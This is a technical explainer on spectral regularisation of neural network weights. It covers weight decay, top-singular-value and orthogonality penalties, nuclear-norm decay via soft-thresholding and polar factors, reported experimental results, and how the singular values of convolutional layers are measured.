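Clipping changes singular values directly, while a penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the singular values and must be balanced against the fit to the data. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient of the penalty multiplied by ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. This gradient therefore determines which singular values the penalty shrinks and by how much.

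The table shows how one step of each of three penalties changes a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, ignoring the effect of the data. Each penalty's strength is set so that the largest value falls to 3.6.

| Penalty | Gradient, up to a constant | New singular values | Condition number | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight decay | W | 3.6, 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 | 8 | 1.33 |
| Top-singular-value penalty | σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ | 3.6, 2, 1, 0.5 | 7.2 | 1.41 |
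| Orthogonality penalty | W(WᵀW − I) | 3.6, 1.96, 1, 0.503 | 7.2 | 1.39 |

### Ordinary weight decay

Weight decay penalises half the squared Frobenius norm. The gradient of this penalty is W, so each decay step multiplies W, and therefore every singular value, by 1 − ηλ. This leaves the condition number, stable rank and effective rank unchanged. AdamW applies the multiplication directly to the weights. Adding the penalty to the loss instead would make the shrinkage uneven, because AdamW scales the update to each weight separately.

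Training with weight decay usually changes the shape of the spectrum, even though each decay step shrinks every singular value by the same factor. Gradient updates keep strengthening the directions that help to fit the data, while the others only decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, one step of decay alone multiplies a singular value by 0.99995, and 100,000 steps multiply it by 0.0067. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), stronger weight decay reduced the rank of weight matrices more, and too much of it made their norms collapse.

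*SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) gives another reason for the low rank. Each small batch of data contributes an update of limited rank, and weight decay gradually erases old updates, so recent batches account for most of the matrix. This limits the matrix's approximate rank, and the limit is lower with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay. However, the limit is very loose. Even with one example per batch, the learning rate and decay strength above, and a 10% error tolerance, it is about 30,000, which is more than the full rank of most weight matrices.

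Weight decay also favours low rank when several layers act together. Suppose two linear layers with nothing between them multiply to give a matrix with a singular value of 4. The penalty is smallest when each layer contributes a factor of 2, and the squares add up to 8. For a singular value of 1, the smallest penalty is 2, so the penalty is proportional to the product's singular value, not its square. Decay on the two layers therefore acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) gives the general rule that with L layers, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With more than two layers, it favours a few large values even more strongly.

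### Shrinking only the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, proposed penalising half the squared spectral norm, σ₁²/2, of each weight matrix. A small change dW changes σ₁ by u₁ᵀ dW v₁, where u₁ and v₁ are the top singular vectors, so the gradient of the penalty is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. A gradient step on this penalty, with learning rate η and penalty coefficient λ, therefore multiplies σ₁ by 1 − ηλ and leaves the other singular values unchanged. They argued that weight decay can lose information about the input because it shrinks every direction, whereas their penalty barely affects directions perpendicular to the strongest one.

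The penalty needs σ₁, u₁ and v₁, but not the rest of the decomposition. Power iteration finds them as follows:

1. Start with a random vector v of length one.
2. Compute Wv and divide it by its length to get u.
3. Compute Wᵀu. Its length is the estimate of σ₁, and dividing by that length gives the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

In the example, starting with equal amounts of all four input directions gives estimates of 3.58, 3.98 and 4.00 in the first three rounds. Each round multiplies the share of the second direction, relative to the first, by (σ₂/σ₁)², which is a quarter here. Yoshida and Miyato ran only one round per training step, starting from the previous step's v, which works because the weights change little between steps. The calculation doesn't involve the training data, so one round is enough for a whole batch.

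**Repeating the penalty flattens the spectrum by shrinking whichever singular value is largest.** Suppose the singular values start at 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and each step removes a tenth of the largest. After seven steps, the 4 has fallen to 1.91, so the penalty starts to shrink the 2. It then alternates between these two values until both are below 1. After 21 steps, the singular values are 0.92, 0.96, 1 and 0.5, with a condition number of 2 and a stable rank of 3.0. After 21 steps of ordinary weight decay at the same rate, they would be 0.44, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.05, and the condition number would still be 8.

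In real training, the loss pushes some of these values back up. When the largest singular values are nearly equal, power iteration also separates the leading directions more slowly, which makes u₁ and v₁ harder to identify. The estimate of the spectral norm remains fairly accurate, because the matrix stretches any mixture of these directions by nearly the same amount.

### What Yoshida and Miyato found

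Yoshida and Miyato tried to improve networks' performance on new data by making them less sensitive to input changes. They trained three types of image classifier on three data sets, using batches of 64 or 4,096 images. They compared their penalty (strength 0.01) with weight decay (strength 0.0001), no regularisation and adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The table gives test accuracy for three of the four methods.

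| Network and data | Batch size | No regularisation | Weight decay | Top-singular-value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| | 4,096 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Network in network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6% | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| | 4,096 | 59.7% | 61.8% | 64.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| | 4,096 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
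| | 4,096 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

With large batches, the penalty gave the highest accuracy in all four settings, ahead of weight decay by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. With small batches, the penalty and weight decay each gave the highest accuracy in two settings. Adversarial training was never the most accurate. Yoshida and Miyato did not report how much the results varied between repeated runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

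They also plotted the singular values of one weight matrix from the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, and wrote that the others looked similar. Without regularisation, the spectrum was highly skewed, with a few values much larger than the rest. Weight decay and adversarial training lowered the singular values but left the spectrum skewed. With the penalty on the top singular value, the spectrum was flat, as expected from the arithmetic above.

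These results are stronger evidence about the spectrum than about adversarial robustness. Yoshida and Miyato found that the gap between training and test accuracy was larger when the loss changed more steeply around test images, but they did not measure the trained networks' accuracy under adversarial attack.

Later researchers mostly objected that the penalty acts on the wrong quantity. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) argues that it ignores where real inputs lie. An ideal robust classifier would be almost constant within each class and change sharply between classes. A global penalty would penalise those sharp changes even if they lay far from any real image. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (Johansson, Engsner and colleagues, 2022) calls the layer-by-layer penalty crude for a similar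 reason, and reports better generalisation from penalising the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian.

*Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) reports that a data-independent penalty improved both the accuracy and the robustness of a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain came from images that were close to a decision boundary before the penalty was applied. In the comparison by Newhouse and colleagues, the top-singular-value penalty was not among the best methods under either Muon or AdamW.

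### Pulling every singular value towards one

Orthogonality penalties measure how far WᵀW is from the identity matrix. For a square matrix, the squared Frobenius distance is the sum of (σᵢ² − 1)², which is zero only when every singular value is 1. The gradient with respect to W is proportional to W(WᵀW − I), so the gradient for each singular value is proportional to σ(σ² − 1). In the example, this is 60 for the value 4, 6 for 2, zero for 1 and −0.375 for 0.5. The penalty therefore lowers large values quickly and raises small ones slowly. It cannot raise a singular value of exactly zero, because the gradient there is also zero.

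Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, used this penalty to make networks more robust. After each ordinary training step on a hidden layer, they apply

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This turns each σ into (1 + β)σ − βσ³, another odd polynomial of the kind used for clipping. At β = 0.0003, the strength chosen for CIFAR-10, the penalty pulls singular values toward 1 slowly. A singular value of 0.5 would take about 8,300 steps, or 21 passes through the training images, to reach 0.99 if only the penalty acted on it. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with the penalty, the singular values ended up clustered tightly around 1. Without any penalty they were widely spread, and with weight decay many were close to zero, especially in the later layers.

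Cisse and colleagues tested robustness with FGSM, a weak attack. They also replaced the sums in residual connections with weighted averages, which limits the Lipschitz bound independently of the penalty. The table shows results for wide residual networks trained without adversarial examples and gives the size of the attack as a percentage of the input's length.

| Data set and attack size | Standard network | Orthogonality only | Orthogonality and averaging |
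|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 76.6% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.2% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 44.6% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.2% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 41.2% |

The full method was more accurate than the standard network in all four cases. With orthogonality alone, accuracy was higher than the standard network's against the smaller attack but lower against the larger one. The changed residual connections therefore account for a good part of the benefit, so the results do not isolate the penalty's effect.

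Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, call the squared Frobenius version *soft orthogonality*. They consider it flawed when W has more columns than rows, because WᵀW then has too low a rank to equal the identity, so they propose adding the same penalty on WWᵀ. But both penalties sum (σᵢ² − 1)² over the same singular values and differ only by a constant. Their gradients are therefore identical, and using both only doubles the penalty's strength.

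Another version penalises the spectral norm of WᵀW − I, which for a square matrix is the largest value of |σᵢ² − 1|. Bansal and colleagues describe this as stricter than limiting the spectral norm, since it requires every singular value to be near 1. In the example, though, the penalty would at first act only on the largest singular value. It would start to raise the singular value of 0.5 only after the others had fallen below about 1.32, because |σ² − 1| is 0.75 at both 0.5 and 1.32.

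This version gave Bansal and colleagues their best clean accuracy. They found that orthogonality helped early in training but could be slightly harmful near the end, so they gradually weakened the penalty and removed it after 120 passes through the data. The late harm may occur because equal singular values prevent a layer from giving some directions more weight than others. Newhouse and colleagues note that the inventors of spectral normalisation made a similar objection to Parseval networks.

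### Why a penalty usually sets no ceiling

A penalty stops shrinking a singular value when the loss pushes it up equally hard. Suppose the loss gradient pushes σ₁ up with strength g. Weight decay and the top-singular-value penalty both pull it down with strength λσ₁, so it settles at σ₁ = g/λ. With λ = 0.01, a push of 0.05 gives a singular value of 5, and a push of 0.5 gives 50. Since g depends on the data and changes during training, choosing λ doesn't fix the spectral norm in advance. Orthogonality penalties don't fix it either, but their pull grows with the cube of σ, so they shrink large values much more strongly.

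The exception is when every update has a bounded spectral norm. Under Muon, as in the proof for the soft cap, weight decay and an update together take a spectral norm of w to at most w(1 − λη) + η. Newhouse and colleagues find the limit by setting this equal to w:

w = w(1 − λη) + η, so λη × w = η and **w = 1/λ**

If the spectral norm w is below 1/λ, no step can take it above that limit. If it starts higher, it falls towards the limit. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that each step multiplies the excess over 1/λ by at most 1 − λη, if λη ≤ 1. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the limit is 10. A spectral norm of 20 would fall to at most 19.98 after one step, and the excess would halve in about 350 steps. If the updates can have a spectral norm of up to b before multiplication by η, the limit becomes b/λ.

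Chen and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, Muon with weight decay converges to a point that satisfies the optimality conditions for minimising the loss subject to all singular values being at most 1/λ. At such a point, every direction in which the loss still has a gradient has a singular value of exactly 1/λ. The combination therefore acts more like an upper limit on the singular values than like ordinary decay, and it can flatten the top of the spectrum. The flattening comes from Muon's updates; *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) shows in an idealised model that weight decay itself still shrinks all the singular values uniformly.

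The guarantee is weak at common settings. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) used decay strengths λ of up to 0.2, and even the largest limits each layer's spectral norm only to 5. A stack of ten such layers would have a Lipschitz bound of almost ten million. Limiting each layer's spectral norm to 1 would require λ = 1.

AdamW controls only the size of individual entries in each update, so by the same argument each weight stays at most roughly 1/λ in magnitude. But a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries all equal 1/λ has a spectral norm of 1,000/λ.

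The top-singular-value penalty doesn't keep singular values within the 1/λ limit, even with Muon. If k singular values are tied for largest, an update can raise all of them by η, but the penalty then lowers only one. Each is lowered once every k steps, so they can settle at about k/λ. Newhouse and colleagues left this penalty out of their plot of weight norms because it doesn't enforce a bound chosen in advance.

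### Two meanings of "spectral weight decay"

"Spectral weight decay" can refer to two different penalties. Newhouse and colleagues use the name for a penalty on the largest singular value, which Yoshida and Miyato called spectral norm regularisation. The paper *Spectral Weight Decay* uses it for nuclear-norm decay, which subtracts the same amount from every singular value. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) calls nuclear-norm decay "low-rank decay".

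The two methods have opposite effects on the shape of the spectrum. In the example, the top-singular-value penalty reduces only the largest value, leaving 3.6, 2, 1 and 0.5, and lowers the condition number from 8 to 7.2. Nuclear-norm decay subtracts 0.4 from each value, leaving 3.6, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and raises the condition number to 36.

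## What does nuclear-norm regularisation do?

A nuclear-norm penalty shrinks every singular value of a weight matrix by the same amount, so the smallest ones reach zero first and the matrix's rank falls. Researchers use the penalty mainly to make networks easier to compress, and some have tested whether it also protects them from wrong training labels.

### A convex stand-in for rank

Penalising the rank of a weight matrix directly gives gradient descent no guidance, because rank only counts the non-zero singular values and stays the same when one of them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01. Even the simpler problem of finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) proves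 that, under certain conditions, minimising the nuclear norm instead finds the lowest-rank solution exactly.

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are non-zero, so the nuclear norm is at most the rank when no singular value exceeds 1. Recht and colleagues call it the best convex approximation of rank on such matrices. A convex function has no local minima that are not also global, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in one. The training loss of a neural network is not convex, so Recht and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over to training, but the penalty still tends to make some singular values exactly zero.

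The lasso applies the same idea to linear regression. It penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, whereas ridge regression penalises their squares and only makes them smaller. The difference comes from how strongly each penalty pulls near zero. A penalty of σ²/2 pulls a singular value σ down with strength σ, so the pull fades as the value shrinks. A penalty of σ pulls with strength 1 however small the value is, so it can reduce the singular value to zero in a direction that the data support only weakly.

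The nuclear norm is an imperfect substitute for rank because it also falls when the whole matrix shrinks. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, so penalising it limits the worst-case stretch, but inefficiently. In the running example, with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, nearly half of the nuclear norm of 7.5 comes from the three smaller values, which have no effect on the spectral norm.

### Soft-thresholding

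A *proximal step* looks for a matrix X that has a low penalty but stays close to the current matrix Y. For the nuclear norm, it minimises

½‖X − Y‖² + τ‖X‖\*

where the first term uses the Frobenius norm, the second the nuclear norm, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, proved that the solution keeps the singular directions of Y and replaces each singular value σ with **max(σ − τ, 0)**. This operation is called soft-thresholding.

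A short derivation starts by expanding the squared distance. Only one term depends on the directions of X: the sum of the products of matching entries of X and Y. By an inequality of von Neumann's, this sum is at most x₁σ₁ + x₂σ₂ + …, where the xᵢ are the singular values of X, and it reaches this limit when X has the same singular directions as Y. The best X therefore shares Y's directions, and we can choose each singular value separately by minimising

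½(xᵢ − σᵢ)² + τxᵢ, with xᵢ ≥ 0

The derivative is zero at xᵢ = σᵢ − τ. If σᵢ is less than τ, this value is negative, so the minimum is at zero. With half the squared Frobenius norm as the penalty, the minimum is at σᵢ/(1 + τ), which is positive whenever σᵢ is.

| Threshold τ | Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 | 3.12 | 1.33 | 8 |
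| 0.4 | 3.6, 1.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 4 | 2.60 | 1.23 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 2.36 | 1.20 | 7 |
| 1 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.11 | 3 |

Effective rank and stable rank fall steadily as the threshold τ rises, but the condition number climbs sharply and then drops. At τ = 0.49 the smallest singular value is 0.01 and the condition number is 351. At τ = 0.5 that singular value reaches zero, and the condition number computed from the remaining ones is 7. A matrix whose smallest singular values have shrunk but not reached zero can therefore be much worse conditioned than the original matrix or the final low-rank one.

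Soft-thresholding subtracts min(σ, τ) from each singular value σ, which is the part that clipping at τ would keep. At τ = 1, the example splits into a clipped part with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 and a soft-thresholded part with singular values 3, 1, 0 and 0. Unlike clipping, which never lowers the stable rank, soft-thresholding never raises it as long as some singular value stays above zero, because subtracting the same amount from two unequal numbers lowers the ratio of the smaller to the larger.

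During training, the loss can push a singular value up with strength g while the penalty pulls it down with constant strength λ. The value grows while g is above λ and shrinks while g is below it, so if g stays below λ, the value shrinks to zero. λ therefore determines how useful a direction must be to keep a nonzero singular value, but it does not limit how large that value can become.

### The polar factor and Newton–Schulz iteration

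Exact soft-thresholding needs a singular value decomposition at every step, so most methods for training networks follow the gradient of the nuclear norm instead. Each singular value σᵢ has the gradient uᵢvᵢᵀ, just as the largest one does in the top-singular-value penalty, so the gradient of their sum is

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … = UVᵀ

The polar factor of W has the same singular directions as W, and its non-zero singular values all equal one. Subtracting τ times the polar factor from W lowers each non-zero singular value of W by τ.

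When some singular values are zero, the nuclear norm has no unique gradient because it has a kink there, like the absolute value function at zero. It has many *subgradients*, which generalise the gradient to functions with kinks. The polar factor is the subgradient with the smallest Frobenius norm. Adding to it any matrix that acts only on the directions with zero singular values and has a spectral norm of at most 1 gives another subgradient.

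Newton–Schulz iteration approximates the polar factor using only matrix multiplication. It divides W by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

This is another of the odd polynomials used for clipping. It maps each singular value x to 1.5x − 0.5x³, which moves every value between 0 and 1 closer to 1 and leaves 0 unchanged. In the example, the values start at 0.87, 0.43, 0.22 and 0.11. After five rounds they are 1.00, 1.00, 0.96 and 0.70, and after eight they are all within 0.1% of 1.

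Small singular values take longest to approach one because each round multiplies them by only about 1.5, so a value of 0.001 needs about 17 rounds. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, point out that the approximation fails for directions with small singular values. These are the directions that nuclear-norm decay is supposed to remove.

Muon speeds up the early rounds with the polynomial 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. Five rounds multiply a tiny singular value by about 485, compared with 7.6 for the cubic version. However, Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Polar Express* that this iteration never converges to the polar factor, and that its error levels off at about 0.3. Their method, which does converge, uses a different polynomial in each round, chosen to minimise the worst-case error over a given range of singular values.

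#### Overshooting zero

Soft-thresholding stops at zero, but subtracting a multiple of the polar factor can take a singular value past it. If τ is 0.4 and a singular value is 0.3, the subtraction gives −0.1, so the new singular value is 0.1 and its output direction is flipped. The next step takes it to 0.3 and flips the direction back. Without gradient updates from the loss, the value would keep alternating between 0.1 and 0.3.

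In practice, τ is the learning rate multiplied by λ, so the overshoot is small. An inaccurate polar factor can prevent it. After the matrix is divided by its Frobenius norm, five rounds of Muon's polynomial multiply a singular value by at most 485, so a step can overshoot only if τ is greater than about 1/485 of that norm. Below that threshold, the smallest singular values shrink by a constant percentage, as under ordinary weight decay, and never reach zero.

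*Spectral Weight Decay* compares exact soft-thresholding with the Newton–Schulz version on a language model with 124 million parameters. The two led to almost the same effective rank throughout training, but the exact version ended with a higher validation loss. Applying the exact version only once every 10 to 50 steps made no difference. Exact zeros therefore seem to matter little for language models of this kind.

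### Why weight decay on two factors does the same thing

Ordinary weight decay on two linear layers acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, as the earlier example showed. To prove this for any two matrices, let W = AB and let UVᵀ be the polar factor of W. The nuclear norm of W is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of UᵀABV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the Frobenius norm of UᵀA times that of BV. Multiplying by Uᵀ or V cannot lengthen anything, so

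‖W‖\* ≤ ‖A‖ × ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where the norms of A and B are Frobenius norms. The right-hand side is the usual weight-decay penalty. It equals the nuclear norm when the two factors share each singular value evenly, and minimising the penalty leads to this even split.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) showed that this happens early in training. The loss changes AᵀA and BBᵀ by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their difference, but weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, the difference would halve about every 3,500 steps. Once it is small, weight decay on the factors is almost exactly a nuclear-norm penalty, even if training is far from finished.

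They also solved the case of a two-layer linear network trained with weight decay λ on inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The decay soft-thresholds the singular values of the input–output correlation matrix, so each value s becomes s − λ in the product of the trained weight matrices, or zero if s is below λ. With λ = 0.5, singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 become 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. A single matrix trained with the same decay would have singular values of 2.67, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.33, and keep its full rank.

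Attention layers contain two such products. One is the product of the query and key matrices, which the layer uses to compare tokens, and the other is the product of the value and output matrices. Normally no non-linear function separates the two matrices in either product, so training a transformer with weight decay also penalises the nuclear norm of these products. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters and found that stronger decay greatly reduced the rank of both products, measured as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. In the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, the weight-decay penalty and the nuclear norm were almost equal in every attention head, as the theory predicts.

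Some of this rank reduction seems to help. With a decay strength of 0.25 in the feed-forward layers, the 125-million-parameter models had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 11.63 with no decay on the attention layers, 11.52 with a strength of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on new tasks. Models pretrained with more than the usual decay of 0.1 did better after fine-tuning, sometimes despite a higher loss beforehand. Lower rank in the attention layers is one possible reason, but stronger decay also changed other things, such as how much the models overfitted.

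The equivalence also complicates comparisons between ordinary weight decay and nuclear-norm decay, because in a transformer, ordinary weight decay already penalises the nuclear norm of the attention products. If nuclear-norm decay is applied to each factor and the split is even, a singular value s in the product comes from √s in each factor, so the total penalty is proportional to √s. This penalises small singular values more heavily, relative to large ones, than the nuclear norm of the product does.

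### Nuclear-norm decay in language models

Ordinary weight decay only rescales the weights, so it cannot directly simplify the function computed by a layer whose output is normalised. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* argues that this matters most once a network has memorised its training data and the gradient of the loss has almost vanished. At that point, nuclear-norm decay still changes the relative sizes of the singular values.

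The paper tests this on addition modulo 97, with a two-layer transformer trained on 40% of all possible sums. Nuclear-norm decay brought accuracy on the remaining sums above 95% within 3,000 steps, while accuracy with ordinary decay was still below 50%. The stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to 3 in the first 500 steps. The paper is a preliminary draft, covers essentially one task and does not show that the fall in rank caused the improvement.

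*Spectral Weight Decay* tests the method on a larger scale, with language models of 124, 257 and 500 million parameters. Each step applies the Adam update, then subtracts ηλ times the polar factor of the updated weights. Five rounds of Muon's polynomial approximate the polar factor.

#### Before or after the optimiser step

The decay can use the polar factor of the weights from before or after the optimiser's update. For ordinary decay the choice hardly matters, because the weights barely change in one step, but the polar factor can change abruptly when a singular value is close to zero. Suppose a diagonal matrix has entries 1 and 0.05, and the optimiser moves the second entry to −0.055. With τ = 0.02, decay based on the new weights moves that entry towards zero, to −0.035. Decay based on the old weights uses the entry's old positive sign, so it subtracts 0.02, which moves the entry to −0.075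 and strengthens a weak direction.

In tests on recovering a rank-16 matrix from noisy data, using the updated weights reduced the average error by about 1% to 6%. In language models, the two versions behaved almost identically at a learning rate of 0.005. At 0.010, the updated-weights version reached a lower effective rank but a higher loss. The paper recommends the updated-weights version as the default because both versions take the same amount of computation.

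#### Rank and compression

In the model with 257 million parameters, a decay strength of 0.7 cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay. Validation loss rose by 1.10%.

A weight matrix with low effective rank can be replaced with two thinner ones. An m × n matrix has mn entries, while two factors of rank r have r(m + n), so a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix takes up less space in factored form only if r is below 640. *Spectral Weight Decay* cuts each matrix to roughly its own effective rank, using a compression method that takes account of the layer's typical inputs. This preserved the model's quality, but truncating further damaged it sharply.

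When validation loss was allowed to rise by 4%, the largest model could be compressed 1.89× after nuclear-norm decay, compared with 1.14× after ordinary weight decay. The compressed model ran 1.18 times as fast as the uncompressed one, compared with 1.01 times for ordinary decay. The speedup is smaller than the compression ratio because two matrix multiplications replace one, and it appeared only with large batches.

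Pretraining with another optimiser, Lion, gave a trade-off between loss and rank similar to Adam's. Preparing an already trained model for compression was harder, as 1,000 steps of the decay reduced effective rank by only 15.9% and raised validation loss by 2.46%. With Muon, lower rank came with a steep rise in loss. A plausible explanation is that Muon gives every direction in an update about the same strength and so keeps rebuilding the weak directions that the decay removes.

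### SLORR and the Hoyer penalty

*SLORR* (González-Martínez and Liu, 2026) adds a low-rank penalty to the training loss and computes its gradient with six rounds of Polar Express. One version penalises the nuclear norm. The other uses the *Hoyer penalty*, the squared nuclear norm divided by the squared Frobenius norm, which in the example is 56.25 / 21.25, or 2.65. The Hoyer penalty is 1 for a rank-one matrix and equals the rank when the nonzero singular values are all equal. Scaling the whole matrix doesn't change it, so training cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking the weights.

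**The Hoyer penalty makes the largest singular values larger.** González-Martínez and Liu prove that a small step on the penalty alone raises the singular values that exceed a certain level and lowers those below it. The level is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the nuclear norm, here 21.25 / 7.5 = 2.83. A step that moves each value away from this level by a tenth of its distance gives 4.12, 1.92, 0.82 and 0.27. The effective rank falls from 3.12 to 2.83, but the spectral norm rises and the condition number almost doubles, to 15.4. Soft-thresholding, by contrast, lowers the spectral norm by τ. Getting a small Lipschitz bound would require combining the Hoyer penalty with a separate limit on the largest singular value.

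González-Martínez and Liu designed SLORR for compression and tested it in more than 150 runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both versions generally made image classifiers easier to compress and added less than 8% to training time, but neither was best in every setting. Another method, which recomputes singular value decompositions every five steps, tripled the training time of the largest model. A third method replaces each weight matrix with a product of two matrices and applies ordinary decay to both, relying on the equivalence described above. It needed less computation than SLORR but compressed less well in most tests that started from a trained network.

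In language models with 135 and 560 million parameters, the Hoyer version added less than 1% to training time. It made predictions slightly worse before compression, but clearly better once compression had removed 10% or more of the parameters. Models trained longer were harder to compress, with or without the penalty. A penalty that is too strong can make training unstable, particularly in the Hoyer version.

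### Robustness to wrong labels

A network with enough parameters can memorise wrong labels in its training data, which lowers its accuracy on new data. *Spectral Weight Decay* tests whether nuclear-norm decay limits this. The experiments replace 10% to 60% of the training labels at random, train a network for a fixed number of passes through the data, and measure its accuracy on correctly labelled test data. The table shows average results for a fully connected network with 15 million parameters, trained on 3,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set.

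| Labels replaced | No decay | Ordinary weight decay | Nuclear-norm decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 79.5% | 77.9% | 81.2% |
| 40% | 65.3% | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 63.6% |

The advantage of nuclear-norm decay over ordinary decay grows with the label noise and reaches 17.8 percentage points when 60% of the labels are replaced. The standard deviation between repeated runs was at most about 3 points, so the gains at the two highest noise levels are unlikely to be due to chance. At 10% noise, nuclear-norm decay gave the same mean and standard deviation as no decay, which suggests that tuning had set its strength close to zero. With a recurrent network, the advantage over ordinary decay was 14.4 points at 60% noise.

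The gains were smaller when BERT, an older language model, was fine-tuned on four text-classification tasks. Both kinds of decay acted on the change in the weights since pretraining rather than the weights themselves. With 60% of labels replaced, nuclear-norm decay beat ordinary decay by 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points. On the task with the largest gain, accuracy was 41.0% without decay, 61.3% with ordinary decay and 65.9% with nuclear-norm decay, so most of the improvement came from using either kind of decay.

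The likely explanation is that a correct pattern is common to many examples and produces a few strong directions in the weights, whereas memorising random labels requires many weak ones. Nuclear-norm decay removes the weak directions first. In the MNIST tests, networks trained with it memorised fewer of the wrong labels.

These tests favour the method by evaluating the network at the end of training, on the assumption that no correctly labelled validation data are available for stopping earlier. But separate tuning runs used such data to choose the strength of each kind of decay. Someone with correctly labelled data could also stop training before the network memorises the wrong labels, which might reduce the method's advantage.

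The gains show robustness to label noise, but the paper does not test adversarial inputs. Memorising wrong labels seems to depend on the directions with small singular values. The most a layer can amplify a change to its input depends instead on its largest singular value, which nuclear-norm decay shrinks by the smallest proportion.

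## How are the singular values of a convolutional layer measured and changed?

Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, over the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix, which has singular values. The layer stores the kernel rather than this matrix, which is usually too large to decompose during training.

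### Why the kernel is not the layer's matrix

Take a signal of four numbers and the kernel (1, 2, 1). Each output is twice the number at its own position plus its two neighbours. At the ends, the layer needs numbers from outside the signal. *Zero padding* supplies zeros, while *circular padding* takes the number from the opposite end. The layer's matrix is therefore one of these:

```
Zero padding     Circular padding
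2 1 0 0          2 1 0 1
1 2 1 0          1 2 1 0
0 1 2 1          0 1 2 1
0 0 1 2          1 0 1 2
```

Real layers also have channels, which are parallel images such as the three colours of a photograph. A layer with 16 input and 16 output channels, a 3 × 3 kernel and a 32 × 32 image has only 2,304 weights, but its matrix has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns. Computing the singular values of a matrix this size took over 400 seconds in *LFA applied to CNNs* (Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025).

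A common shortcut is to reshape the kernel into a small matrix with one row per output channel, as Yoshida and Miyato did for their penalty. In the example, this matrix is the single row (1, 2, 1), and its only singular value is √6.

| Matrix | Singular values |
|---|---|
| Reshaped kernel | 2.45 |
| Layer with zero padding | 3.62, 2.62, 1.38, 0.38 |
| Layer with circular padding | 4, 2, 2, 0 |

The reshaped kernel describes how one output responds to the inputs under the kernel. It leaves out the overlap between neighbouring kernel positions, which lets a change to one input affect several outputs. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2026) points out that, after reshaping, a 3 × 3 convolution with 8 input channels is indistinguishable from a 1 × 1 convolution with 72.

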